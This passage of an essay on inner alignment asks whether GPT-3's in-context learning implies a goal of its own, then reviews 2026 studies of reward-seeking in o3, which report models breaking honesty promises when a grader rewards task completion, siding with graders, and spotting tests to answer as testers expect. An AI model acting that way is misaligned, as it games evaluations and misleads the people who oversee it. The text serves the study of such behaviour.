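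An inner learner that does whatever each prompt asks could still have a goal of its own, just as a person who does whatever each employer asks may be doing it for the money. To test for this, experimenters could write prompts that reward very different things and check whether the model keeps producing some outcome even when doing so lowers its score. They would also have to rule out more ordinary causes, such as a habit of writing in a certain style, which would be much harder than measuring few-shot accuracy.

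### What was GPT-3's own objective?

Judging whether a mesa-objective in GPT-3 is misaligned requires knowing GPT-3's base objective. A question on the Alignment Forum showed that this objective is harder to specify than it seems. "Predict the next word" is incomplete, because the right prediction depends on where the text comes from. The asker suggested adding that the text is typical internet text from 2019, or that it is a random sample from GPT-3's training data. The most exact version would exclude any text in the dataset that GPT-3 did not see.

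Defining GPT-3's base objective only on the training data is exact but not very useful, because the definition doesn't determine which prediction would be right for a prompt outside that data. GPT-3 could then never fail at its base objective on a new prompt, so inner misalignment would be impossible by definition. Defining the objective as expected reward doesn't help either, because there is no more reward to expect once training has stopped, unless the model can persuade someone to resume it.

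Whether the inner learner has served the base objective or departed from it depends on the standard used to judge its output. Suppose a few-shot prompt gives sixteen film reviews with the wrong labels, then a new review to label. Another wrong label is probably the better prediction of how the document continues, but a user who wanted to know whether the review was positive would call it a mistake.

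Hubinger replied that this was the wrong question and that people should instead ask for GPT-3's "training story", which has two parts. The training goal is the kind of model the developers hope to get, and the training rationale is why they expect training to produce that model rather than another, such as a deceptive one. On this approach, it no longer matters what technically counts as the base objective or the mesa-objective.

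I think this is an improvement because it replaces a question about definitions with one about evidence. It also clarifies the limits of in-context learning as evidence. A model that predicts text by inferring what sort of document it is reading would learn from examples in its prompt, and so would a model that predicts well in order to reach some further end, so we can't use in-context learning to determine which kind of model we have.

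Demski noted in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that GPT-3 continues a misspelled prompt with more misspellings, and he expected it to do the same with bad reasoning. To get better evidence, he proposed training a second model to predict which answers get upvotes on question-and-answer websites, then fine-tuning GPT-3 to write answers that this model predicts will get upvotes. If GPT-3 became much more helpful, that would suggest it already contained the knowledge needed for better answers before fine-tuning. Demski would have taken this as bad news, and would have been more concerned the more GPT-3 improved.

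But the experiment would measure hidden knowledge, not a hidden aim. Demski acknowledged the difference, noting that an image classifier contains far more information about images than its labels reveal. He also attributed GPT-3's seemingly deliberate mistakes to its being trained to imitate people rather than help them. When a commenter insisted that GPT-3 was a predictor and not an agent, Demski replied that this was the question at issue. He had "no idea" whether GPT-3 searched internally.

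### Evidence from reinforcement learning in 2026

The best recent evidence of goal-like behaviour in language models comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training GPT-3 never had. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the process that grades it and acts on what it expects that process to reward.

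A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other described the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

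| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion, % | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty, % |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with graders over other authorities. When neither authority was a grader, their preferences changed little, which suggests the training had not just made them more obedient to everyone.

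This is much closer to an objective than anything in the in-context learning results, because the same preference for the grader appears across tasks and grows with training. But Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. They also treat reward-seeking as behavior on a particular kind of task, not as a fixed trait. The test doesn't establish internal search either, since a model could pass it by following a learned rule such as "do what the grader likes".

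The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One course project on one model is limited evidence, but it counts against treating reward-seeking as an automatic result of reinforcement learning.

Alexander Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, thinks current models seek reward fairly consistently. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), he distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. A boat that learned to spin in circles in a racing game hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. Good or bad behaviour alone therefore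 doesn't show whether a model is seeking reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare.

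*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to track traits that the reward doesn't target. In its simplest form, it reads:

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is 1 for answers that show the trait and 0 for the rest, and w is the factor by which training multiplies how often an answer occurs. Suppose that 20 percent of a model's answers contain reasoning about the grader, and that an update makes those answers 1.5 times as common relative to the others. The covariance of w and z is 0.08 and the average of w is 1.1, so the share rises by 0.08/1.1, or about 7 percentage points, to 27 percent. If no answers show the trait at first, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread. In the paper's small simulations, traits correlated with good answers became more common although the reward did not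 include them.

This resembles Gwern's argument that varied text favours general methods, but varied reinforcement learning favours a way of getting reward. GPT-3 trained only on existing text, with no grader whose preferences it could learn and exploit.

### From learning in context to having goals

The inference from "GPT-3 learns in context" to "GPT-3 has goals" has several steps. For each step, the table lists a system that fits the argument up to that point but not beyond it, and the premise that would make the step sound.

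| Inference | A system for which it fails | Premise that would mend it |
|---|---|---|
| It improves with examples, so it runs a learning procedure | The weather table with an entry for each length of rainy streak | It learns rules that its weights could not have stored |
| It runs a learning procedure, so it is an optimizer | The urn that counts heads and tails | It scores candidates against an objective that it represents |
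| It is an optimizer, so it has an objective of its own | A general program that minimizes whatever loss a user types in | The objective stays the same when the prompt calls for another |
| It has an objective of its own, so it has goals in the world | A program that always minimizes squared error | The objective ranks the effects of its outputs, and its choices change with the effects it predicts |
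| It has goals in the world, so they are not the intended ones | A maze system that learned to seek doors, as its designers wanted | It competently pursues something else where the two come apart |

Better few-shot scores can support only the first of these inferences. Even if a model learned a whole language from its prompt, that would not be evidence about whether its objective outlasts the prompt. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that varied situations favour internal search, which is relevant to the step from learning to optimizing. That argument doesn't establish the later premises, because a search can serve whatever objective the prompt provides.

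A system can also have something like a goal without going through the earlier steps. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at one temperature without learning anything. Similarly, reinforcement learning could give a model a fixed preference for pleasing graders without giving it any new ability to learn from examples.

But the two abilities can work together. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked o3 for an odd number, but a block of data in the prompt showed that a grader would reward even ones. o3 followed the grader. It learned which answer would be rewarded from the prompt, but its preference for satisfying graders came from training. Learning from the prompt also makes such preferences harder to measure. When the researchers stated a grader's preference in the prompt, some models recognized the conflict as a test and chose the answer they expected the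 testers to approve of. This is partly why the researchers used fine-tuning to change what the models believed about their graders.
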